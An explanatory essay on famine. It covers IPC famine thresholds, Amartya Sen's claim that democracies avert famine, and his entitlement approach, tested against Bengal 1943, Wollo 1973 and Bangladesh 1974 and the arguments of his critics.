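# Famine, entitlement failure and the argument that democratic feedback prevents slow disasters

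## What counts as a famine, and what exactly did Sen claim about democracy?

A famine is a food crisis that causes many more deaths than normal in a limited time and area. Much of the modern debate about famines goes back to Amartya Sen, an Indian economist who lived through the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child. Sen argued that people starve when they lose the means to get food, which can happen without a fall in the food supply. He also argued that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because a government that faces elections and public criticism has strong reasons to prevent one. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, by the journalist Massing (2003), credited this second idea with influencing a generation of scholars, officials and relief workers. Testing it requires definitions of both famine and democracy, and people who disagree about the evidence often disagree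 about one of those definitions.

### Famine, chronic hunger and starvation deaths

Researchers measure the toll of a famine as excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Counting only people who starved would miss many victims, because hunger also kills by weakening people against disease. The official toll for the Bengal famine of 1943 was 1.5 million. In The New York Review of Books in 1982, Sen put the extra deaths at around 3 million, counting the years up to 1946. Such figures depend heavily on the baseline and the period. For the Chinese famine of 1958–61, estimates range from 16.5 million to almost 30 million.

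Chronic undernutrition is a long-lasting lack of adequate food or nutrients that shortens and damages lives without a visible crisis. *Hunger and Public Action*, by the economists Dreze and Sen (1989), distinguishes it from famine, which the book ties to acute starvation and a sharp increase in mortality. Excess mortality doesn't capture chronic hunger because it counts only deaths above the normal rate. If undernutrition kills the same number of infants in a district every year, those deaths are part of the normal rate and don't count as a famine, however high the number. A country can therefore succeed in preventing famine while doing little to reduce chronic hunger, as Dreze and Sen said of India after independence in 1947. In their account, China did far better than India against everyday hunger but still had the famine of 1958–61.

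Isolated starvation deaths are also distinct from famine. A family may starve in a region where the death rate barely changes. Sen noted in 1982 that Indian newspapers prominently reported "pockets of acute starvation", but he did not treat these as exceptions to his statement that India had had no major famine since independence.

The definition of famine can decide a dispute. Dreze and Sen list the Indian state of Bihar in 1967 among the threats of famine that never materialised, while Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, calls the same episode the Bihar famine. Daniel (2005), in *Sen on famines and democracy*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, described a collapse in food production, an epidemic of malnutrition and a shocking rise in death rates in Zimbabwe after 1999. He nevertheless offered to bet large sums that Zimbabwe had not had a famine in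 Sen's sense, because it had not had mass deaths from starvation as distinct from malnutrition. Someone who looked only at excess mortality might well conclude that it had had a famine.

### The IPC thresholds

Aid agencies and governments now mostly rely on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, a system that began in Somalia in 2004 and sorts households and areas into five phases of food insecurity. Version 3.1 of its technical manual, still the current edition in September 2026, sets three conditions for famine in an area:

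- **Food:** at least 20 per cent of households have an extreme lack of food.
- **Child malnutrition:** at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished. This means that their weight is more than two standard deviations below the median for their height, or that they have oedema, a swelling caused by fluid.
- **Deaths:** at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Where the estimate is too uncertain to rule this rate in or out, analysts may rely on a rate of four a day per 10,000 children under five.

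Deaths from violence and other injuries do not count towards the third condition. The IPC uses "famine" only for areas and "catastrophe" for households in the same state. An area can contain many such households without being in famine, either because they make up less than a fifth of the population or because the lack of food has not yet raised malnutrition and deaths to the famine thresholds.

These thresholds are rates, with no minimum death toll. The smallest population the IPC will classify is 10,000 people. At two deaths a day, a population that size would lose 180 people in three months, compared with fewer than 45 at the rate the manual associates with minimal food insecurity. The famines Sen based his argument on killed hundreds of thousands or millions of people. A crisis can therefore meet the modern definition and still be too small to count against a claim about "major" or "substantial"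 famines.

Analysts can seldom carry out full surveys in a war zone, so the IPC recognises two grades of evidence. The IPC (2025) requires clear evidence on all three conditions for famine "with solid evidence". For famine "with reasonable evidence", which the IPC called "Famine Likely" until 2022, clear evidence on two is enough if analysts reasonably judge that the area has probably reached the third threshold too. For this grade they may also use children's upper-arm circumference, with a threshold of 15 per cent of children measuring below 125 millimetres or having oedema.

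The arm measurement was central to a dispute in 2025. In August the IPC's Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent experts, found famine in Gaza Governorate. COGAT (the Israeli body that coordinates government activities in the Palestinian territories) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) rejected the finding, and their first objection was that the 15 per cent threshold had been misused. The threshold was in the IPC manual before the Gaza analysis, but analysts may use it only together with other evidence on the causes of malnutrition. The IPC also acknowledges in the manual that arm measurements and weight-for-height usually agree only about 40 to 50 per cent of the time. How well arm measurements could stand in for weight-for-height in Gaza was therefore a legitimate technical question, and the use of the word "famine" partly depended on the answer.

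### How a famine unfolds

The IPC's five phases follow the order in which a household's defences give way.

| Phase | Situation of households | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Meet food and other essential needs in the usual ways | Under 0.5 |
| 2. Stressed | Eat just adequately but cannot afford some other essentials | Under 0.5 |
| 3. Crisis | Have gaps in their food, or avoid them only by giving up assets they live from | 0.5 to 0.99 |
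| 4. Emergency | Have large gaps, or limit them only by emergency measures and selling off assets | 1 to 1.99, or over twice the usual rate |
| 5. Catastrophe or famine | Have an extreme lack of food after trying everything | 2 or more |

Suppose the rains fail in a farming district. The harvest is poor, and labourers who would have earned wages bringing it in have little or no work. Grain prices rise. (A price rise can also start the process after a normal harvest, if some people's incomes do not keep up.) Families get by for a while by eating less, switching to cheaper food, borrowing, and putting off other spending.

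After that they begin to sell what they own, starting with small things and ending with plough animals, tools and land. Because many families sell at the same time, the price of animals tends to fall just as the price of grain rises. Dreze and Sen point out the danger to herders, who normally sell meat and other animal products to buy cheaper calories from grain. They can starve while they still have a herd. Distress sales also leave a family unable to earn a living the next season, even if relief arrives.

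When people have little left to sell, they leave for towns, relief camps or another region. They arrive weak, in crowded places with bad water and few clinics, where measles and cholera spread easily. Parts of this sequence appear in the World Health Organization's description of Sudan in allAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026). On top of war and mass displacement, drought over roughly half the country had reduced the food supply and raised prices. A poorly nourished population was running short of clean water and health care.

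Large-scale deaths come late in the process. The IPC notes a time lag between food insecurity, malnutrition and mortality, and according to its fact sheet, many people will have died by the time anyone declares a famine. The earlier stages, however, show up in rainfall records, grain and livestock prices, and clinic admissions. The IPC's September 2026 bulletin, *SOMALIA* (2026), set out where famine might develop between October and December. Relief makes some difference even at an advanced stage. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) described a recurring cycle in Gaza: restrictions on supplies increased malnutrition, the IPC issued an alert, more supplies came in and malnutrition eased slightly, and a few months later the restrictions returned.

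Famine is in this respect a slow disaster, a harm that builds over months or years and leaves time to stop it if someone makes those in power act. In war, though, a siege can shorten that time, and an army that wants people to go hungry can keep relief out.

### Sen's claim from 1982 to 1999

Sen's claim began as a comparison between India's record since independence and the Chinese famine, news of which had taken nearly twenty years to come out. In his 1982 essay, "How Is India Doing?", he wrote that a fraction of that death toll in India would have caused a storm in the newspapers and turmoil in parliament, and that the government would almost certainly have had to resign. He concluded that the Indian system tolerates hunger as long as it is quiet but does not permit a famine. He drew the same lesson about newspapers and democracy from the Soviet famines of the 1930s and the Cambodian famine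 of the 1970s, but he stated no rule for all democracies.

Seven years later, Dreze and Sen placed the argument in a wider account of "public action", which for them included action by citizens as well as the state. They counted social criticism and political opposition as "adversarial" action against hunger and warned that the state's work easily deteriorates without public vigilance. They attributed India's escapes from famine in 1967, 1973, 1979 and 1987 largely to public intervention. They described the causes of the contrast with China as complex, both economic and political.

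By the 1990s Sen's claim covered all of history. In *Freedom Favors Development*, Sen (1996) wrote that "no substantial famine" had ever struck a democratically governed country with a relatively free press. He specified that the country must be independent, hold regular elections, have opposition parties that can voice criticism, and let newspapers question government policy without extensive censorship. The best-known version, in his book *Development as Freedom* (1999), is bolder. As Daniel quotes it, the world has never seen a famine "in a functioning democracy", whether rich or poor, with India, Botswana and Zimbabwe as the poor examples. This version drops "substantial" and replaces most of the earlier conditions with "functioning".

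Each qualifier excludes some possible counterexamples. "Independent" excludes colonies, so the Bengal famine under British rule counts as a famine without democracy. "Substantial" excludes small famines and scattered starvation deaths, but sets no minimum number of deaths. The free press condition excludes elected governments that censor the news, although "relatively" and "extensive" leave the degree open.

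"Functioning" is the vaguest of these words. It plausibly excludes states that hold elections but do not control their territory, and states whose voters cannot in practice remove the government. But it also allows a circular defence, as Scott Martens observed in a comment below Daniel's post, because one can always reply that a democracy that had a famine was not functioning. Sen applied the term loosely to Zimbabwe. Daniel regarded the Zimbabwe of the 1990s as Robert Mugabe's one-party state, but Chris Bertram, another commenter, pointed out that a later passage in the book refers to a functioning multiparty democracy and again gives Zimbabwe as an example. Fixing the standard before looking at the famines avoids the circularity. A reasonable standard, close to Sen's 1996 list, is regular contested elections, opposition parties and a largely uncensored press.

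### A regularity, a cause or a guarantee

Sen's sentence has at least three meanings, and evidence that damages one may leave another untouched.

As a historical regularity, Sen's claim is that famines and functioning democracies have not coincided so far. One clear case would refute it. It could also be true for reasons unrelated to voting or newspapers, since most democracies have been rich and rich countries have other protections against famine. Sen raised this possibility himself in 1996 and replied that poor democracies had avoided famine too, and that in India famines continued until shortly before independence and then stopped. The Indian evidence is suggestive, but democracy arrived there as colonial rule ended and as agriculture, stagnant for decades, began to grow faster than the population.

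Read as a causal claim, the sentence means that elections and a free press make famine less likely. This could be true even if a democracy had a famine, provided that similar countries without those institutions fared worse. The causal claim is harder to defend in other ways, because its defenders must show how the institutions bring about relief and compare countries that face similar shocks.

On the strongest reading, Sen claimed that a democratic government is guaranteed to prevent famine. He came closest to saying this in another 1999 text, "Democracy as a Universal Value". In a passage that Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes, he wrote that a democratic government facing elections and criticism "cannot help but make such an effort". Even there, he claimed only that the government would try. It will succeed if famines are as easy to prevent as Sen believed and if it can reach the people at risk.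 In 1996 he had been more guarded, warning against exaggerating what democracy can do and calling political rights "permissive advantages", whose effect depends on how people use them.

The causal claim is the most useful of the three for judging the value of elections and newspapers. Whether the regularity holds depends on how one classifies a few difficult cases, and hardly any institution could meet the guarantee.

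### Famine in late 2026

Famine has become more frequent in the past few years, although it kills far fewer people than it did in the middle of the twentieth century. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) records confirmed famine in parts of both Gaza and Sudan during 2025, the first time in the report's ten editions that a single year had two. In May 2026 the IPC (2026) referred to the Sudanese towns of El Fasher and Kadugli as "previously classified in Famine", but it attributed the improvement largely to people having moved elsewhere. In October it warned of a growing risk of famine in parts of Darfur and Kordofan, and the Food Security Portal (2026) reported a sharp rise in admissions of severely malnourished children in North and South Darfur. In Somalia the IPC sees a risk of famine among displaced people in the city of Baidoa if floods and displacement are worse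 than expected. On 27 November Schoenthaler (2026) reported in the Reuters article *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* that two United Nations agencies saw the gravest threats in Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen. Aid to those five fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025, and the cuts have also weakened the collection of the data that would reveal a famine. Even so, recent death tolls are far below that of China's famine around 1960, which killed at least 16 million people. The IPC puts deaths in the four famines confirmed between 2011 and 2024 in the tens of thousands, and a toll many times higher would still be a small fraction of China's. This long-run fall in deaths is weak evidence for Sen's claim about democracy, because China has had no comparable famine since 1961 and has remained a one-party state.

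## How can people starve when there is enough food?

Sen's confidence that governments can stop famines rests partly on his account of what causes them. The usual explanation is food availability decline, a fall in the total food supply per person. This is the natural explanation after a drought or flood, but a national total doesn't show who gets the food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen treated a shortage as only one possible cause of starvation, which researchers have to check for in each famine. In his article *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981), he wrote that famines "often" occur without a significant fall in food per head.

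Sen's alternative, the entitlement approach, starts with the question of how a person who needs food gets it. In *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, a 1985 lecture, he called this the "acquirement problem" and complained that many economists had neglected it.

### Endowments, entitlements and the starvation set

An endowment is what a person owns, including land, animals, savings and the ability to work. Few people can live by eating what they own, so they use it to get food and other goods. Sen lists four lawful ways to come to own something. For food, these amount to growing it, buying it, working for it, and receiving it from someone who lawfully owned it.

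How much food a person can get from an endowment depends on the terms on which they can convert it. For a labourer, these include the daily wage, the number of days with work and the price of rice. For a farmer, they include the yield of the land and the cost of seed. Sen calls these terms together the exchange entitlement mapping, a rule that gives, for each possible endowment, every bundle of goods that its owner could lawfully obtain. Those bundles make up the person's entitlement set, or entitlement for short. The word does not imply moral approval, since the law may entitle a merchant to a full warehouse while a hungry family outside it is entitled to nothing.

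*The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) includes unemployment benefit in a person's entitlement set because the recipient has a legal claim to the money. It excludes charity and stolen food because the person has no legal right to either.

A person suffers an entitlement failure when none of the bundles of goods they can legally obtain with their endowment, meaning their labour and what they own, contains enough food. The starvation set consists of all the endowments that lead to this failure on current terms. Someone whose endowment is in this set will starve unless charity or theft makes up the difference.

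The notation is simplest for a person who buys and sells at fixed prices. Let *x* be the endowment, written as a list of quantities, and *p* the list of prices, so that *p·x* is what the whole endowment would fetch. The entitlement set is then

*E(x) = { y : p·y ≤ p·x }*

or, in words, every bundle *y* that costs no more than the endowment would fetch. (The mapping is *E* itself, the rule that turns any *x* into such a set.) If *F* stands for all the bundles that contain enough food, the starvation set is

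*S = { x : E(x) ∩ F = ∅ }*

which means every endowment whose entitlement set has no bundle in common with *F*. At fixed prices there is a simpler test. A person is in the starvation set if *p·x* is less than the cost of the cheapest adequate diet. Sen's full version also covers production, which he treats as an exchange with nature, and people whose own buying and selling moves the price.

People can enter the starvation set in two ways. Their endowment may shrink, as when a farmer sells land or a labourer falls ill, or the terms on which they exchange it for food may worsen, so that the same endowment is no longer enough. The second change is harder for an outsider to notice because the person still owns the same things.

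### A labourer's wage

Suppose a labourer earns 40 rupees a day and rice costs 10 rupees a kilogram. A day's wage buys 4 kg, and the family needs 2 kg. Then a building boom in a nearby city raises the labourer's wage by 30 per cent, to 52 rupees, but triples the price of rice, to 30 rupees, even though the harvest hasn't changed. The wage now buys about 1.7 kg, which is less than the family needs.

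In terms of the test above, the endowment is one day's labour. Its value rose from 40 to 52 rupees, but the cost of an adequate diet rose from 20 to 60. The family entered the starvation set when the price of rice passed 26 rupees, even though its earnings were rising.

When the price of rice rises, the rice that a labourer's family can no longer afford goes to people whose incomes rose faster, or is stored until the price rises further. A neighbouring share-cropper, who farms someone else's land for a share of the crop, still takes home the same amount of rice. Losing work could also ruin the labourer at the old prices. If a day's wage bought 4 kg of rice, work on only two days in five would give the family an average of 1.6 kg a day.

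### Direct failure and failure through exchange

When a household can no longer grow enough food for itself, Sen speaks of a direct entitlement failure. When it can no longer get enough by selling something and buying food, he speaks of a trade entitlement failure. For people who live by selling one thing, the most food they can get is

*quantity sold × price of the thing sold ÷ price of food*

A jute grower can buy less rice if a flood ruins his crop, the price of jute falls, or the price of rice rises. A labourer who finds no work earns nothing to buy food with. For a farmer who eats the rice he grows, prices don't matter, only the size of his own harvest, which may fail in a year when the region as a whole does well.

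Osmani sorts the possible causes a little differently, into loss of endowment, failed production, failed exchange and failed transfers. A fisherman who depends on rice may lose his boat (endowment), catch too little (production), or be unable to buy enough rice because the price of fish has slumped (exchange). The state may stop paying a pensioner (transfer).

Sen says that a household has "trade-independent security" if it can feed itself from its own production whatever happens in the markets. Landless labourers, barbers, weavers and factory workers do not have it. He considers countries especially vulnerable to famine after a large class of wage labourers has formed but before the state provides social security.

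### Bengal, 1943

Several events in 1942 threatened Bengal's rice supply. Japan occupied Burma, which cut off rice imports, and in October a cyclone struck, followed by floods and a fungus that attacked the crop. The winter harvest, by far the largest of the year's harvests, was 83 per cent of the previous four years' average. The official Famine Inquiry Commission concluded that a serious shortage of rice was the primary cause of the famine.

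Sen recalculated the supply, largely from figures in the Commission's own report. For 1943 he added together the winter crop of December 1942, the spring and autumn crops of 1943, and net imports. The total was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years but 13 per cent above the figure for 1941, when there was no famine. He then corrected for wheat, population growth and the late arrival of imports in 1943, and where the data were uncertain he chose assumptions that counted against his own case. Food per head still came out nearly 7 per cent higher than in 1941. The Commission had also blamed low stocks of old rice, but it had no figures for them. (Other researchers dispute the harvest estimates on which this comparison depends.)

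Prices changed far more than supply. In Calcutta, rice sold wholesale for 13 to 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kg) in December 1942 and for 37 rupees the following August. Sen took rural wages from the logbooks of a farm and a dairy near the town of Bolpur, which recorded unskilled men's daily pay. In the table, December 1941 equals 100.

| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice that a day's wage bought |
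|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| January 1944 | 257 | 168 | 65 |

At these rates a day's pay bought roughly 2.5 kg of rice in December 1941 and 0.6 kg in May 1943. The figures come from one locality, but the Commission's cruder index for the whole province also implies that agricultural wages lost about two-thirds of their value in grain between 1939–40 and 1943.

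People who sold things their neighbours could do without were in similar trouble. By the summer of 1943, a haircut in Bolpur bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941, and the same quantity of milk bought less than a quarter as much. Villagers who are short of money for food stop paying for haircuts and milk, so distress spreads from one occupation to the next. Sen calls this "derived destitution". Fishermen also suffered because the authorities had removed larger boats from much of the province to keep them from a Japanese invasion force.

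The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and two colleagues surveyed 386 villages soon after the Bengal famine of 1943. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6 per cent of fishing families and 4.6 per cent of agricultural labourers' families became destitute, compared with 1.3 per cent of peasant and share-cropper families. In five badly affected villages in Faridpur district, another researcher found that 52 per cent of labourers' families had become destitute and 40 per cent had been "wiped off". The figures for peasants and share-croppers were 18 and 6 per cent.

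The entitlement approach predicts this pattern, but a severe shortage could also have produced it, because a shortage raises the price of rice and does the most harm to people who have to buy their food. The case against a shortage in Bengal therefore depends mainly on the estimates of supply.

If supply held up, something else must have raised the price of rice. Sen's explanation was tentative because the data did not allow a firm one. The government was spending heavily on the war and paying for much of it by printing money. People with war-related jobs could outbid villagers for rice, and official schemes in Calcutta supplied food to more than a million employees and their families. Early in 1943, farmers and traders held back more of the winter crop than usual because they expected the price to keep rising, and other people bought in panic. A ban on exports between provinces kept cheaper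 rice out of Bengal, where the winter crop fetched about 14 rupees a maund, compared with just over 6 in neighbouring Orissa. Sen called the result a "boom famine", in which some people starved partly because others had more to spend.

The government of India, which answered to London and not to Indian voters, spent these months estimating the shortage in tons. The gap looked manageable against the whole Indian cereal crop, and in March 1943 the Viceroy reported that the food situation in India generally was much improved. Sen judged that officials had been "fairly right" about the quantity of food and "disastrously wrong" in their theory of famines. They never formally declared a famine. A declaration would have triggered the Famine Codes, administrative rules from the 1880s that required relief and public works. Bengal's governor explained that he did not have the food to supply the rations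 the codes prescribed.

### Wollo, 1973, and Bangladesh, 1974

Food production collapsed in Wollo, a province in north-eastern Ethiopia, after the rains failed in 1972 and again in the spring of 1973. Estimates of the deaths in Wollo and other provinces between 1972 and 1974 range from 50,000 to 200,000. But Sen estimated that food crops in Ethiopia as a whole fell by no more than about 7 per cent, even assuming the worst districts had grown nothing. A national shortfall of that size does not explain why food did not move to Wollo from elsewhere.

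Sen rejected the idea that people in Wollo starved because bad roads kept food out. The main highway between Addis Ababa and Asmara ran through the worst-affected area, and some grain was leaving the province along it. Prices also suggest that transport was not the problem. Grain would have become very expensive if hungry people had had money but traders had been unable to reach them. In Dessie, the main grain market in Wollo, most prices in 1973 were within a few per cent of their 1970–72 average. The farmers had lost both their own food and the income to buy more. Annual averages can hide a short spike, and Sen mentioned reports of one, but a long shortage among people able to pay would have raised the average more noticeably.

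Afar herders in the north-east had already lost some of their best dry-season grazing to cotton and sugar plantations. Sen estimated that in the Ogaden region, where famine came a year later, the amount of grain a typical family could get for its animals fell by about 85 per cent. The drop in the price of animals relative to grain accounted for more of this loss than the deaths of animals did.

A famine followed the 1974 floods in Bangladesh, but the main crop they damaged was not due for harvest until November, when the worst of the famine was over. More food was available per head in 1974 than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Mymensingh, Rangpur and Sylhet, which researchers singled out as the famine districts, had grown between 10 and 22 per cent more rice than in 1973. Between June and October, though, the amount of rice a day's wage could buy fell by 70 per cent in Mymensingh and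 58 per cent in each of the other two districts. The floods also took away farm work in what is normally the busiest season. In the relief kitchens, 81 per cent of people had less than half an acre of land, compared with 33 per cent of households in the villages surveyed.

The explanation is less complete than the one for Bengal. Rice prices had been climbing since January, well before the floods, and Sen lacked the data to say why. Across all nineteen districts, the fall in wages measured in rice matched the severity of the famine only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would be a perfect match). The shortage theory fit the districts worse, because those with the least food per head tended to have the least famine.

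### Restoring purchasing power as well as moving food

A trader who took grain to Dessie in 1973 would have found few buyers among the starving. Sen concluded that moving food into such a place does not by itself help people who have no means of getting it. Cash, whether given directly or paid as wages for relief work, would have let them buy grain and given traders a reason to bring it. The Indian state of Maharashtra was using relief work on a large scale in those years.

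Cash aid can fall short, though, if it raises the price of food. The labourer's family in the example above is 8 rupees a day short. If the government gives 8 rupees to that family alone, the family can buy its 2 kg of rice. But if every labourer in the district gets 8 rupees and no extra rice arrives, the price will rise above 30 rupees and the payment will be too small. In 1800 Thomas Malthus, the economist best known for his theory of population, described this happening in England, where parishes raised their allowances to the poor to keep up with the price of wheat, the price rose again, and the parishes had to pay still more.

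Sen turned Malthus's argument into a small model with a fixed supply of grain. In the model, allowances paid to the poor raise the price of grain, but they also give the poor a larger share of it, because better-off people buy less when it is expensive. Malthus thought that the allowances had saved many people from starving. But anyone who has to pay the higher price without receiving an allowance is in danger. Sen used a second model to show how the food guaranteed to wartime Calcutta could have harmed rural labourers in Bengal in this way.

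Because extra grain holds the price down, Sen insisted that relief needs a large public stock of food whatever caused the famine, and he agreed with the criticism of the British authorities for failing to import more into Bengal. The government of Bangladesh had too little grain in stock in 1974. At one stage its relief kitchens and those of private groups were feeding 4.35 million people, but in Mymensingh and Rangpur the daily wheat ration in October was only 452 calories. Grain imports in September and October were less than a fifth of their level a year earlier. The United States had threatened to cut off food aid unless Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba, and by the time Bangladesh gave in and shipments resumed, the famine was largely over.

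A government that watches only the harvest may act too late. Sen used the term "Malthusian optimism" for the assumption that all is well as long as food output keeps up with population, and he held it partly responsible for millions of deaths. Better warning signs from his case studies are how much grain a day's wage or a goat will buy and how many labourers are out of work.

For the longer term, Sen recommended permanent guarantees, through social security and protected employment, so that a family's access to food would not depend on improvised relief. He argued that without their benefit systems, Britain and the United States would have had widespread starvation given the unemployment of the time, despite their high average incomes.

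## Does the entitlement account survive its critics?

Many disputes over Sen's work come from confusing his method with his finding. The method is to ask what each group of people could lawfully obtain and what changed before they went hungry. The finding is that several famines, above all Bengal's in 1943, happened without a serious shortage of food. In his defence of Sen, Osmani argued that the method would stand even if Sen had misread Bengal. Sen had called the approach "a general framework for analysing famines rather than one particular hypothesis".

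Sen was partly to blame for the impression that entitlement failure and food shortage were rival explanations of famine. In his papers of the 1970s, "entitlement" covered only what people could get through exchange, so it did not apply to a farmer who starved because his crop failed. *Poverty and Famines* widened the term to include production and the loss of assets, but many readers kept to the earlier definition.

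### Was Bengal short of rice?

Daoud (2017), in *Synthesizing the Malthusian and Senian approaches on scarcity*, compared four estimates of Bengal's food supply. The last column of the table is derived from the yearly figures in that comparison.

| Estimate | Foods counted | 1943 against 1941 | 1943 against the 1938–42 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine Inquiry Commission (1945) | Rice | +13% | −5% |
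| Sen (1981) | Rice and wheat | +11% | −7% |
| Goswami (1990) | Rice, adjusted for stocks | −4% | −13% |
| Islam (2007) | Rice and wheat | −2% | −12% |

By every estimate, Bengal had less food in 1943 than in an average recent year. Sen relied instead on the comparison with 1941, since a shortage that caused no famine in 1941 cannot by itself explain the famine of 1943. The Commission similarly observed that the main crop had also partly failed in 1928, 1936 and 1941, but the price of rice had risen only a little in those years.

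Comparing 1943 with 1941 is fair only if Bengal had similar stocks of old rice in both years. Three good years came before 1941, but only one year of recovery came before 1943. Estimates of that recovery differ, with Sen's series rising by 31 per cent between 1941 and 1942 and Goswami's by 6 per cent. The Commission estimated that old and new rice together would last about 49 weeks in 1943, but it assumed the figure for old rice. Without data on stocks, nobody can rule out that they were low.

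In *A Further Rejoinder*, the economist Peter Bowbrick gave a much lower estimate of the 1943 supply. He thought it was the lowest in at least fifteen years and probably 11 per cent below 1941, because Bengal had lost 30 per cent of its winter crop as well as its Burmese imports. He cited Goswami's analysis as confirmation, although Daoud's table shows Goswami's estimate of the fall from 1941 as only about a third as large. Bowbrick also attacked the crop statistics, which contemporaries such as Mahalanobis had condemned as unreliable. If they were that unreliable, they are no better evidence for a large shortage than for a small one.

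The historian Mark Tauger argued with Sen in The New York Review of Books over brown spot, the fungus that attacked the winter crop of 1942 (Tauger and Sen 2011). He cited evidence from two research stations hundreds of miles apart, where none of fifteen winter varieties resisted the fungus and yields often fell to a tenth of the previous year's. He added that the weather had favoured the disease all over Bengal and that Sen's production figures were mainly forecasts.

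Sen answered that two stations in two of Bengal's twenty-seven districts could not represent the whole province, and that he had used the Commission's corrected table. He was right about the stations, but his defence of the table is weaker. According to Tauger, the Commission had corrected the area under rice but kept the forecast yields, and a fungus lowers a field's yield without changing its area. Sen maintained that the corrections covered yields as well. But the passage he quoted describes officials estimating each year's yield as a proportion of a "normal" one rather than measuring the harvest.

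### Where did the rice go?

Sen's account can also be checked without the crop figures. Ignoring waste, any year's supply of rice has to add up:

*supply = eaten by the destitute + eaten by everyone else + added to stocks + sent out of the province*

If supply held up while the destitute ate far less, other people must have eaten more, or stocks or exports must have grown. Bowbrick took Sen to mean that about 100,000 new war workers and their families had eaten the food the destitute went without, and calculated that each would have needed 60 to 120 times the normal amount. This is unfair to Sen, who also blamed hoarding and the official schemes that fed Calcutta. But Bowbrick also calculated that the people of Calcutta would have had to eat more than three times their normal amount to cause the shortage, and he said wartime records showed them eating less than usual.

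The remaining explanation is hoarding, which Ó Gráda (2010) examined in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* using official correspondence and newspapers of the time. In 1943 the Bengal government searched the province for hidden rice and found about 100,000 tons in stocks of 400 maunds (15 tonnes) or more, roughly 1 per cent of a normal year's crop. That figure excludes smaller hoards, but for these to have held a million tons, ten million households would each have had to put away 100 kg.

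The blogger pseudoerasmus, in *Markets & Famine*, summarises two further arguments from Ó Gráda's books. First, when a bumper crop came in at the end of 1943, hoarders should have rushed to sell and the price should have collapsed, but it stayed above its pre-1943 level. Second, many families who owned land and grew food had to sell their land or go to the towns as paupers, which suggests a general shortage. The second argument is weaker, since smallholders who bought part of their rice would have been in trouble whether the cause was a general shortage or entitlement failure.

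Ó Gráda also points out that Bengal had little margin. A normal crop of 9 million tons provided less than 2,000 calories a day for an adult man, so even a modest fall was dangerous. In his conclusion, he put more weight on the lack of political will to divert food from the war effort than on speculation (quoted in the blog post *the causes of bengal famine*, 2015).

Scholars still disagree. The historian Benjamin Siegel wrote in *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* that later work had largely affirmed Sen's position, while Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, called the refutations of it "incontrovertible". In 2011 Sen listed a 1977 book by M. M. Islam among the studies that supported him, although Islam, in a 2007 article, had treated the fall in supply as an important factor that Sen left out.

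The evidence best supports a position between Sen and his critics. Bengal probably had no more food than in 1941 and clearly had less than usual, which weakens Sen's claim that the supply hardly mattered. But a shortage of this size does not explain why the price of rice rose severalfold, or why fishing families became destitute at seven times the rate of peasants and share-croppers. According to Daoud, rationing could have given everyone a barely adequate diet despite the shortage.

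Critics have raised similar doubts about Sen's other cases. The web page *Academics contest Amartya Sen's "facts" on famine* quotes the demographer Tim Dyson's 1996 conclusion that falls in food supply, though far from complete explanations, were probably involved in all five famines Sen studied. Later studies of Wollo tended to find a steeper fall in food supply than Sen had estimated. By 2011 Sen had moved some way towards his critics, writing that declines in supply had been "extremely important" in Ethiopia and the Sahel in the 1970s, but he conceded nothing on Bengal.

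### Four limits that Sen named

In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen listed four situations that his approach handles badly. People may choose to go hungry, epidemics may cause most of the deaths, it may be unclear who owns what, and people may seize food outside the law. He thought these cases were usually secondary. Alex de Waal, who studied the 1984–85 famine in Darfur, western Sudan, argued in 1990 that they were central to recent African famines. In *Entitlements Analysis*, Gasper (1993) suggests that Sen's concepts reflect the conditions of Bengal, where many of the victims were labourers with little to sell and the colonial administration kept order.

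De Waal saw families go hungry while they still had animals they could have sold, because selling them would have ruined the family the following year. On Sen's definition these families had not suffered an entitlement failure, since they could still have obtained enough food. Osmani replied that the definition only needs a longer time span. Let *E₂(x)* be all the pairs of bundles, one for this year and one for next, that a family can obtain from its endowment *x*, and let *F* again be the bundles with enough food. The family suffers an entitlement failure over the two years if

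*E₂(x) ∩ (F × F) = ∅*

or, in words, if no pair has enough food in both years. A family with one ox can sell it and eat now, or keep it to plough with and eat next year. The family can choose when to starve but cannot avoid starving. This answers the objection in principle, but a researcher would now have to know what the family could expect from next year's harvest and prices.

The objection about disease is more serious. De Waal found that deaths bore little relation to how much command over food a region or social group had lost. He attributed much of the difference to epidemics among people displaced by war and hunger. Osmani accepted that command over food cannot explain this pattern, and limited the approach to the causes of famine, leaving out its later course. That omission is large in the case of Bengal, where deaths from starvation peaked before November 1943 but deaths from cholera,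 malaria and smallpox peaked afterwards, and in 1944 there was more food per head than the pre-famine average. Someone who planned relief solely from Sen's theory would have had no reason to send vaccines or clean water.

Osmani deals with unclear ownership by reading "legal" broadly enough to include custom, which covers land that a village holds without written title. This reading helps less with how food is divided within a household. Gasper describes Naila Kabeer's case studies of rural women in Bangladesh and the Gambia, in which she found that a woman's share of the food depended on bargaining, on her own earnings and on how far her family could intimidate her, so no rule of law or custom gives such a woman a definite set of bundles.

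De Waal's example of seizure came from Mozambique, where the rebel movement RENAMO took food from peasants. The peasants starved even though the grain was still legally theirs. A theory of lawful entitlements seems unable to account for war famines of this kind, which are caused by the illegal destruction of people's access to food.

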